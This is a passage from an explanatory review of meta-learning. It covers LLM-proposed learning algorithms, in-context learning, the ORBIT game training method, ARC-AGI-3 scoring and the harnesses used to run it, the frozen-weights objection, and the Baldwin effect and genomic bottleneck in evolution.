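The language model's proposals were clearly the best for a simple optimiser with eight easily understood inputs, both on the training tasks and on new ones. For the loss function of PPO, a standard algorithm, they were the worst on the training tasks but the best on new ones. The best proposals closely resembled PPO, which people had already tested on a wide range of tasks. The language model failed on OPEN, a learned optimiser from 2024 with about 20 inputs, when it started from the simplest optimiser. When it started from Adam, it found a rule that generalised better than the trained network but was very close to Adam. The method could not be used for LPG because there was no known algorithm to start from.

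These proposals appear to need few resources partly because the count leaves out earlier work. People spent decades developing algorithms such as Adam and PPO, and the language model was trained on descriptions of them. That training is also part of what it took to produce the proposals, though it is shared with the model's other uses. The proposed optimisers also needed a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, which uses experience on the new task.

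Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the expense. o3-mini dates from early 2025, so its failure with 20 inputs may be weak evidence about newer models. *DiscoGen* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a generator of algorithm-discovery tasks, in areas from offline reinforcement learning to predicting greenhouse gases. With more tasks, researchers can test whether a proposed algorithm works on problems other than the one the search selected it for.

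### Whether open-ended search is too expensive

Lehman (2025), in a commentary on DiscoRL, describes the ultimate promise of meta-learning as automating the search for learning algorithms, which could in theory take over much of machine-learning research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that outer loops will play such a large role. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he distinguishes outer loops that do most of the work of designing a learning algorithm from those that adjust a handful of settings in an algorithm people designed. He expects the second kind to be useful, but has argued elsewhere that the first requires too much computation, because every candidate has to learn for a long time before anyone can judge it. He estimates that even ambitious searches make only about 100 bits' worth of choices, far less information than the code of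 a complete learning algorithm contains.

DiscoRL is hard to reconcile with the claim about a handful of settings. Its predecessor LPG had about 200,000 weights, which is far more than 100 bits even if each weight carries only one bit of useful information. The number of possible rules matters less than the estimate implies, because a gradient search doesn't try them one by one. Meta-training also gave y and z uses that nobody had specified. These outputs often rise before large rewards and carry information about how random the agent's future choices will be.

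But people still designed most of the learning algorithm in each of these systems. For DiscoRL, they chose the agent's network, the gradient training that moves its outputs towards the targets, the measure of distance to those targets, and the value prediction that the agent learns alongside y and z. The outer loop filled in one important part of this design. VeLO determines how gradients change the weights, but people decided to use gradients. The search with the language model could in principle write any program, but its best results stayed close to PPO and Adam, which people had designed.

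The evidence on how much compute these searches need is less favourable to Byrnes than it was in 2022. VeLO fits his argument well, since it took thousands of TPU-months and gave disappointing results on larger tasks. The search for Disco103 took two and a half days on hardware that a large company can easily provide, and the resulting rule works on games it had never trained on. His argument remains strong for algorithms that can only be judged after very long training. DiscoRL avoids much of that training by judging a rule over short windows, which works only if rules that help soon also help later.

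Searching with small models and short runs would also reduce the resources needed, if the resulting rules worked at larger scale. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL's rules can train agents with many more weights, and on much more data, than the agents used to find them. VeLO, however, became unstable when training a language model with eight billion weights and did worse than an untuned hand-written optimiser.

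## Language models that learn from their context

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. After training, it can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. If the prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model supplies its translation. This is in-context learning, which TabPFN and the Adaptive Agent also do. Their makers set up an outer loop to produce a fast learner, whereas next-token training has no separate tasks and no reward for learning quickly.

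The ability of language models to learn from their context became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) credit the GPT-3 report with showing that a large language model can carry out a task after a few demonstrations in the prompt, without any weight updates.

### How next-word training produces a learner

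Next-word training minimises the average of

−log q(next token | all earlier tokens)

This is the loss that TabPFN uses, with the text so far in place of the labelled rows. The training texts include recipes, contracts, word lists, tables and exam papers, and the same weights have to predict all of them. The texts aren't labelled by kind, so the network has to infer the kind from the beginning of each one. A list of word pairs is in effect a small dataset. A network that uses the first ten pairs to predict the eleventh gets a lower loss than one that ignores them, so training favours weights that learn from earlier parts of the text. In the same way, reward training on slot machines favoured networks that used past rewards.

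*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) treats the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks. It proves that, under mild assumptions, a model trained on this mixture can learn those tasks efficiently from examples in its input, even though a prompt made of strung-together examples looks very different from ordinary text. In this setting, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it.

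A small calculation shows why identification is fast. Suppose a task accounts for a fraction p of the training text, and each example in the prompt is r times as likely under this task as under the alternatives. After n examples, the odds in favour of the task are

p / (1 − p) × r^n

With p = 1/1,000 and r = 10, the probability of the right task is 1% after one example, 9% after two, 50% after three and 91% after four. A task a thousand times rarer needs only three more examples to reach 91%. But if p is zero, no number of examples is enough, as with the fair coin.

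Sometimes the examples may help just by bringing back data the model has memorised. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that prompts with examples brought out much more memorised training data than prompts without them. Where examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with the amount of memorised data that surfaced. The inputs of the examples, without their labels, did the most to bring it out. The correlation doesn't prove that memory caused the improvement, but it makes a good score on a published dataset weak evidence of learning from the prompt.

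Next-word training does not always produce an in-context learner. A network can also store the answers in its weights. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models training as a choice between the two. It derives conditions on the training data under which in-context learning appears, and others under which it fades with further training.

### De Wynter's test of whether this is learning

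de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper accepted at the ICLR conference in 2026, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but that only experiments can show how well it works. The paper reports a large-scale study that removes or accounts for other explanations of a good score, including memorised answers, pretraining, differences between the examples and the test cases, and the style and wording of the prompt.

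As the number of examples grew, accuracy depended less on the model, how the prompt was written, or how the examples had been chosen. Despite this consistency, de Wynter concludes that the models were picking up regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to shifts in the distribution of the data. This sensitivity was worse with some prompting styles, especially chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. Accuracy also varied between tasks that were formally similar.

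Suppose the task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, and all the examples are short. A learner that understands the rule can apply it to a string of any length, but one that has only picked up what short strings with an even number of ones tend to look like will do well on other short strings and badly on long ones.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning has a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks, though in another, milder version of the abstract de Wynter also calls it "an effective learning paradigm". De Wynter last revised the study in February 2026, so it can't cover the models that made the largest gains on unfamiliar games later that year. It also concerns learning from examples that someone else supplies, while a game player has to obtain its own.

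### ORBIT, a language model meta-trained on games

Language models have often been poor at collecting their own examples. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which leading models explored unreliably even on slot-machine problems. To address this, they published ORBIT (Online Reinforcement-Based In-Context Training) in February 2026. It trains a pretrained language model with much the same outer loop that RL² used for a small recurrent network.

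They used three sizes of Qwen3, an open family of language models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Five games served for training and two for testing:

| Game | Use | What the player has to find out | Most steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Training | How often the opponent plays each hand | 5 |
| Minesweeper | Training | Where the mines are | 8 |
| Hangman | Training | A hidden word | 10 |
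| Wordle | Training | A hidden word, from marks on each guessed letter | 10 |
| Blackjack | Training | Which cards are in the deck | 4 |
| Maze | Test | The route to the goal | 9 |
| Mastermind | Test | A three-digit code | 3 |

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw one instance of a game, such as a particular Minesweeper board.
2. Let the model play it for three episodes, with the record of earlier episodes still in its context.
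3. Do this four times for the same instance.
4. Count the wins in each of the four runs and subtract the average of the four.
5. Change the weights to make the moves in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely.

If the four runs win 0, 1, 1 and 2 episodes, their scores are −1, 0, 0 and +1. A run in which the model loses the first episode but learns enough to win the next two therefore scores higher than one in which it wins the first by luck and then loses twice.

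The researchers tested the 8-billion-weight model on 256 instances of each test game. They compared it with the original model and with one trained on the same five games by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded single episodes. The success rates in the third episode were:

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
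| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

In the maze, ordinary training achieved about two-thirds of ORBIT's gain, so most of the gain didn't require training across episodes. The two trained models also explored about equally well. After failing in the first episode, the original model reached an average of 1.6 new places in the second, compared with 4.1 after ordinary training and 4.7 after ORBIT. Mastermind is better evidence for ORBIT, because ordinary training made the model slightly worse there.

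Larger models gained more, mainly in the third episode. The 14-billion-weight model sometimes did worse than smaller ones in the first episode, perhaps because it spent that episode exploring. Averaged over both test games, it roughly matched GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort. The scores in the comparison of sizes are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on the test games.

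These games were "unseen" only in the sense that they were not part of ORBIT's training. Mastermind has a lot in common with Wordle, as both give feedback on guesses at a hidden sequence, and Qwen3's pretraining text very likely included the rules of Mastermind.

A success rate of 59% is also far from perfect play. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible codes, and the task stays the same across episodes, so a player gets nine guesses in all. A careful player who used all the feedback would almost always know the code by the third episode.

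ORBIT's outer loop needed little extra experience. It made 100 weight updates, each from 64 runs of at most 30 moves, for a total of at most 192,000 moves. The Adaptive Agent and its teacher needed 125 billion steps. ORBIT could use so little because Qwen3 had already learned what a maze, a code or a wrong guess is from pretraining on trillions of words. The 192,000 moves therefore cover only the improvement of an existing learner, and producing the whole system took far more data.

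### How ARC-AGI-3 measures the learning of new games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well a system learns games it should never have seen before. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes each game as a series of puzzle levels on a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions on what the actions do or how to win, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

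The games rely only on ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers also had a practical test for whether two games were too alike. If one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the second game was probably not new enough. This test is a rough version of the measure of task distance that meta-learning researchers have asked for.

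Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in them. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize tests companies' models on them without publishing the games. The last 55 are for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics.

The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. For each level, let a be the model's actions and h the human baseline, both counted on first contact with the game. The level score is

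S = (h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. In official tests the run ends at five times the human number, where a completed level would earn 4%. A level the model doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game is the weighted average

E = Σ l × S(l) / Σ l

where l is the number of the level, so the fifth counts five times as much as the first. E can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which keeps a fast start from making up for unsolved levels.

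Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions, and a model completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%. If it had matched the human baseline on all three, it would have scored 40%.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this rule counts only actions in the game, not thinking. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures sample efficiency on a new task, but not the computation used to achieve it.

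The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The often-repeated claim that people solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by some of its testers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

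### From 0.5% to human level in six months

At release, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50% in the paper's April revision. In July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model's successor scored 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives later results, which the foundation announced on 4 December:

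| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The scores before September come from ARC Prize's official setup at the time. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model sees each turn. The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember.

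OpenAI explained the problem in July, when it investigated the low score of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the hidden reasoning that this model produces before each action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

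September's Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. If that setting produces no hidden reasoning, most of the difference must come from how the adapter keeps the game's history.

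A network with fixed weights holds what it has learned about a new game only in its context, so deleting part of the context deletes part of what it has learned, as with the robot hand's erased memory. The Provider Adapter score is therefore the better measure of how fast the complete system learns, while the Standard score is better for comparing companies and also tests whether a model writes down what it will need later. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standardised setup on grounds of fairness. Astra's 99.9% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the setups differed, though The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison circulated widely. In similar setups the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

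With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It needs less experience than people do on these games, but it costs more. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### How new the games were to the models

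The hidden games rule out memorised solutions, but a company could still train a model on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something similar may have happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which use static coloured grids. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual colour names in its reasoning about the grids, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

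Nobody has shown that such training explains the gains on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic did not explain the jump to 30%, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible factors. Purpose-built systems can also score highly. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that runs offline.

We can't tell from the scores whether the companies trained on similar games. If they did, Astra would be like the Adaptive Agent in XLand, a fast learner on new combinations from a broad family of puzzles that its training covered. If they didn't, its speed comes from more general training and should carry over to a wider range of tasks.

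ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games are deterministic, with fixed goals and a narrow format. People can usually finish them within 20 minutes, so the test provides little evidence about learning over days or years.

### Whether language models fail at games they have not seen

In spring 2026, Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues published a paper arguing that when a language model is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*). NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons: language models train on text rather than on sequences of game states and actions, their successes at well-known games often depend on software written for the specific game, and they lack a way to accumulate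 knowledge over a long period of play.

When the paper came out, the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%, which supported its claim. By July a model had scored 30%, and by September Astra was learning these games from fewer actions than people needed. The paper's statement no longer holds as a general claim about unseen games.

The point about software still partly holds. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in early testing, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter, however, contains no game strategies. It preserves the model's own reasoning and summaries so that the model can accumulate knowledge, which Togelius and colleagues had found it had no way to do.

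They also proposed a much harder test, in which a system would have to play and win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on them and in about the time a person needs, which may be tens of hours. ARC-AGI-3 is far less demanding, because its games have no real-time action, large three-dimensional worlds or goals that take days to reach. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's training data ended. This is better evidence about commercial games, but a sequel shares much with its predecessor, and a single run doesn't show how reliably or how fast the model learns.

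### The frozen-weights objection

Steven Byrnes accepts that a model can pick up facts and simple patterns from its context, but he questions whether a network with frozen weights can do what a learner does when it changes its weights over millions of steps.

His main example is DQN, which starts with random weights and improves over a million rounds of training. Suppose we train a transformer on the whole process to predict DQN's next move, then freeze its weights and let it play. To keep imitating DQN, the transformer would have to improve as DQN does. But DQN improves by changing its weights according to a particular rule, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations alone.

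An ideal predictor that considered every possible program would eventually find DQN's learning algorithm and run it. A real transformer is limited to what its fixed computation can do, and Byrnes thinks it falls far short of running a large learning algorithm for millions of steps. Training then finds the closest available imitation, which may work briefly but fail over longer runs. He thinks this holds even if the model can write out thousands of intermediate steps.

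He applies the same argument to people. A language model may imitate someone who has just studied a new branch of mathematics for a month, because its training text includes people who know that subject. He argues that it can't imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to years spent building a field nobody has written about. He expects that a model given a textbook from an entirely unfamiliar science in its context could not understand, criticise and extend it.

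A context can hold far less information than weights can, as a rough calculation shows. The Qwen3 models in ORBIT had room for 32,768 tokens, and a token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most 17 bits, so everything such a model learns about a new task has to fit into about 70 kilobytes. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes, more than 200,000 times as much. This limit hardly matters for a puzzle game whose rules fit on a page, but it matters a great deal for skills that nobody can write down briefly, such as recognising thousands of kinds of object.

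### Replies to the objection

Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced algorithm distillation in 2022. They recorded the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning agents, from first attempts to skilled play, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. On new tasks of the same kind, the transformer improved from episode to episode with its weights frozen, and it needed less experience than the agents whose histories it had trained on.

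This shows that a frozen network can imitate improvement as well as skill. But the tasks came from small families in which the main unknown was something like the location of a goal, and identifying one hidden fact is far easier than learning a game from random weights. Byrnes is reluctant to take the result at face value, and Lin and colleagues note that many methods of this type train from scratch or on narrow data, which limits how well they generalise to unseen tasks.

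Another reply is that a model can keep what it learns outside its weights, in notes or a database, and look it up later. Byrnes answers that this stores information but does not build new ways of thinking, and that no set of notes could replace the twenty years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a leading expert.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour makes it harder to separate information from skill. In ARC-AGI-3 it invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened in the game. These programs are procedures, and later ones built on earlier ones. Software also has no fixed size limit, so the 70-kilobyte argument doesn't apply to it in the same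 way.

Still, each set of tools served a single short game. Nobody has shown that a model with frozen weights can keep building such tools for years and end up with the equivalent of a new science. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. If so, a frozen model can find something that was not in its training text, though it did this within an existing field, using concepts it had learned in training.

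The remaining reply gives up the frozen weights. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network that takes in a document and produces a change to the language model's weights in one step. The change has a compact form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a table of weights W, the new weights are

W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the two together contain only 65,536, few enough for another network to produce directly.

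The model can then use what the document says without keeping it in the context. In DiscoRL's terms, the second network is a learned update rule, and training it in advance in an outer loop replaces the gradient steps that would otherwise follow each new document. The method removes the limit on context length, but Byrnes doesn't count it as the kind of learning he means. The second network is frozen, so it can only make the kinds of change its training prepared it for. It also needs a document that already contains the knowledge, while DQN discovered how to play without one.

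A company could instead let a model collect experience and keep updating its weights by gradient descent on that experience. Byrnes leaves open whether such a system would work. His objection wouldn't apply to it, because the lasting improvement would come from continued training rather than from a frozen network imitating a learner. But the system would need far more data for each new skill than the few examples used in in-context learning, unless someone found a more efficient way to update the weights.

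## Biological evolution and the brain

A brain keeps changing its connections throughout life, so Byrnes's objection to frozen weights doesn't apply to it. But its connections aren't random to begin with, and some of an animal's abilities come from evolution. Zador points out in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow.

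Evolution resembles an outer loop, and each brain an inner learner. A lifetime corresponds to one task, the number of offspring to the score, and the genome to what the outer loop adjusts. As in evolution strategies, the outer loop receives little more than a single number from each lifetime of experience.

The analogy is loose, though. Nobody draws the tasks from a distribution, and selection favours anything that leads to more offspring, whether faster learning, thicker fur or a reflex that needs no learning. Genes also don't transmit what an animal learns during its life, such as where a squirrel found the best trees. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued that learning can still steer evolution, through what biologists now call the Baldwin effect. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive, and their descendants may eventually have it from birth.

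### Twenty connections and one useful setting

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested the idea on a deliberately extreme problem. An organism has a network with 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations helps it reproduce. A network with 19 connections right is as useless as one with none, so selection can't favor any organism until one gets all 20 right.

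Each connection has its own gene, which can be right, wrong or undecided. An undecided gene produces a switch that the organism sets by trial and error. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, describe the simulation with its original settings:

1. Create 1,000 organisms. Each gene has a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being undecided.
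2. Let each organism try up to 1,000 random settings of its switches. It stops if it finds the useful combination.
3. Give each organism a fitness that depends on how quickly it succeeded.
4. Pick 1,000 pairs of parents, with fitter organisms more likely to be picked. Each pair has one child, which takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other after that.

If an organism succeeds on trial g, its fitness is

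1 + 19 × (1 − g / 1,000)

An organism with all 20 genes right has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1.

The chance that an organism in the first generation has no wrong gene is 0.75^20, or about 3 in 1,000. The rest can never succeed. The organisms with no wrong gene have about 13 switches each on average. With 13 switches, one guess in 8,192 is right, so an organism that makes 1,000 guesses has an 11% chance of success. With ten switches, the chance is 62%. Averaged over all possible numbers of switches, an organism with no wrong gene has about an 18% chance, which gives a 43% chance that at least one organism in the first generation succeeds.

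Suppose one organism does so on trial 400. Its fitness is 12.4, so it becomes a parent about 25 times, while each of the others does so about twice. Its children don't inherit the switch settings it found, but they do inherit some of its right genes, along with stretches that contain no wrong ones. As wrong genes become rarer, more organisms can succeed, and those with fewer switches succeed sooner and have more offspring. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to "a partial, and otherwise useless, subset of the required genes".

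In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the population found the useful setting after producing far fewer than 1,048,576 organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. But many genes remained undecided. An organism with three undecided genes needs eight guesses on average, which gives it a fitness of about 19.85 instead of 20, so selection only weakly favors replacing the last few undecided genes with correct ones.

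Fontanari and Santos therefore object that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, whereas the Baldwin effect also requires the learned behaviour to become innate. They reran the simulation many times, ending each run only when the correct genotype had taken over or could no longer arise. All 20 right genes took over in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one in ten million runs. They also found that too much learning hinders the process. The best limit was around 256 guesses rather than 1,000, because being born with the answer gives little advantage if everyone can learn it quickly.

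An organism with 17 right genes and three switches needs eight guesses, while one with 20 switches needs about a million. Evolution has given the first organism a strong prior. But if the environment changes so that one of its 17 fixed connections is wrong, the organism will never find the new setting, just as the learner trained on biased coins never recognised a fair one. Because the simulation has only one task, it shows how evolution can build in part of an answer, but not how it could produce a learner that copes with many different tasks.

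The simulated problem is also unlike most problems in nature. Hinton and Nowlan concede that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if natural problems can be solved by small improvements, and Fontanari and Santos think structures that are useless until complete are unlikely to exist. An organism in the simulation must recognise the useful setting when it finds it, and that ability must have evolved beforehand.

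### Evolving the starting weights of a network

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) replaced random guessing, a very poor way to learn, with gradient training. In each generation, they briefly trained a population of small networks, then measured their performance. The three best networks became parents. Their children received the weights the parents had before training, with small random changes, so nothing the parents had learned passed to them directly.

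In one task, the networks had to match items to their attributes, such as a canary to its ability to fly. The networks evolved for 4,000 generations, with 100 rounds of gradient training in each lifetime, and showed no visible improvement. But when Midler and Vazquez trained networks from the last generation for longer, the networks reached the target after 148 rounds, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved.

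The evolved networks also learned to separate plants from animals and birds from fish at the same time, whereas networks with ordinary training learn the first distinction before the second. Rabinowitz's meta-trained networks similarly learned strong and weak patterns together.

After 2,000 generations of evolution, the networks were no better than untrained ones at the other task, balancing a pole on a moving platform. The evolved networks kept the pole up for about five steps out of a possible 1,000. However, their choices between left and right agreed with those of successfully trained networks more often than chance. Midler and Vazquez tested whether evolution had made learning faster on the matching task, but not on this one.

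With 100 networks per generation, evolution used 40 million rounds of training to produce weights that save 1,449 rounds each time they are used on that task. The weights would have to be used about 27,600 times to save as much training as evolution used. They were also evolved and tested on the same task, so the experiment shows that evolution can prepare a network to learn one task quickly, but not that the network can learn new tasks quickly.

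eLife published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* in August 2026 with its reviews, before any revision. The journal's editors call the work useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objects that earlier researchers had already found the algorithm. In 2017, Finn and colleagues introduced MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), whose outer loop searches for starting weights that work well after a few gradient steps. ES-MAML, from 2020, does this with evolution strategies. A 2018 paper by Fernando and colleagues is titled *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*. The reviewer also says that Keesing and Stork's *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, from 1990, appears to show that the benefit depends strongly on how much the networks learn in each lifetime.

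Midler and Vazquez distinguish their method from Hinton and Nowlan's by saying that the earlier simulation passed learned connections on to the next generation. It did not, as Hinton and Nowlan state in their abstract. Midler and Vazquez's analysis of learning order may still be new.

The other reviewer doubts that selection contributes much, and asks for a comparison with networks that alternate between a little training and random changes. Because children inherit the weights from before training, gradient steps can't simply add up over the generations. Still, the study lacks a control that picks parents at random, which would show how much selection contributes. The same reviewer would also have preferred evolution on a range of tasks, which is closer to what animals face.

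### A genome too small to list the connections

The children in this experiment inherit every weight in the network. An animal can't do that, because its genome is too small. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Storing even one bit per synapse would take nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or more than 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

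Some animals have genomes large enough to specify which of their neurons connect to which. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table of its neural connections would take about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million bits.

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. In his view, the genome instead contains rules for wiring a brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. But a spider needs more specific wiring than a grid to build a web, so it isn't obvious that compact rules are enough.

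Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this with two artificial networks. The larger one does the task, and the smaller one acts as its genome. Each neuron in the larger network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. Training repeats three steps:

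1. Train the large network on the task for a while.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights as well as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those the small network produces, and start again.

Compact rules can specify a neural network that does something useful before any training of its own. In one case, a small network generated the roughly 600,000 weights of a larger network for recognising handwritten digits. The small network had 322 times fewer weights, yet the network it generated recognised 94% of digits before training, compared with 98% after full training without compression. With 1,038-fold compression, the starting accuracy was still 79%. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, 92-fold compression gave a starting accuracy of 76%, compared with 10% for guessing and 89% after full training.

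However, the generated networks did not learn faster than ordinary ones. Their accuracy followed the same curve from a higher starting point. They are still more sample-efficient by Botvinick and colleagues' definition, but this advantage comes from starting with part of the answer and may not carry over to a new task. The network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights.

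The results were better when the original task was harder. An earlier version of the study, by Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022), used the network generated for CIFAR-10 as a starting point for recognising house numbers, which cut training from 20 passes through the data to about one. Copying all the original weights worked equally well, but the small network used 92 times fewer numbers. When the researchers transferred only the lowest layer, which detects simple features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the direct copy after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

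Compression also helped a simulated cheetah adapt to stronger gravity. Without compression, cheetahs often learned odd ways of moving forward, such as tumbling or sliding on their backs, and these failed when gravity rose by 50%. Cheetahs generated by the small network ran normally. They also did badly at first under the new gravity but adapted much faster. A small genome may filter out tricks that work only under one set of conditions.

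These experiments do not simulate evolution, because both loops use gradients and the "genome" in step 2 copies what the large network learned during its lifetime. Koulakov and colleagues acknowledge that this inheritance of learned traits is biologically unrealistic, but they expect the overall effect to resemble Darwinian evolution.

### Learning loops within a lifetime

If the genome can't specify most of the brain's connections, the brain must set many of them during life, and some of that process may itself be meta-training. Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and several colleagues at DeepMind proposed this in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, helps with planning and decisions.

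The standard theory of reward learning centres on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release in short bursts. The bursts appear to signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and this signal strengthens or weakens connections. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex also track recent actions and rewards, which suggests a second learning system there. Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal network over many related tasks, and that the network can then learn quickly through changes in its activity, as the recurrent networks trained on slot machines do.

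They tested the theory by training a recurrent network, freezing its weights, and comparing it with results from animals and people. In one of the animal experiments, monkeys chose between two targets that gave juice with changing probabilities. Neurons in their prefrontal cortex carried information about the last choice, its reward and the current value of the targets. Units in the frozen network carried the same information, and the network divided its choices between the targets much as the monkeys did.

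In another experiment, people adjusted their choices faster when payoffs kept changing than when they were stable. The network did the same with its weights frozen, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. Its learning rate on the task was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

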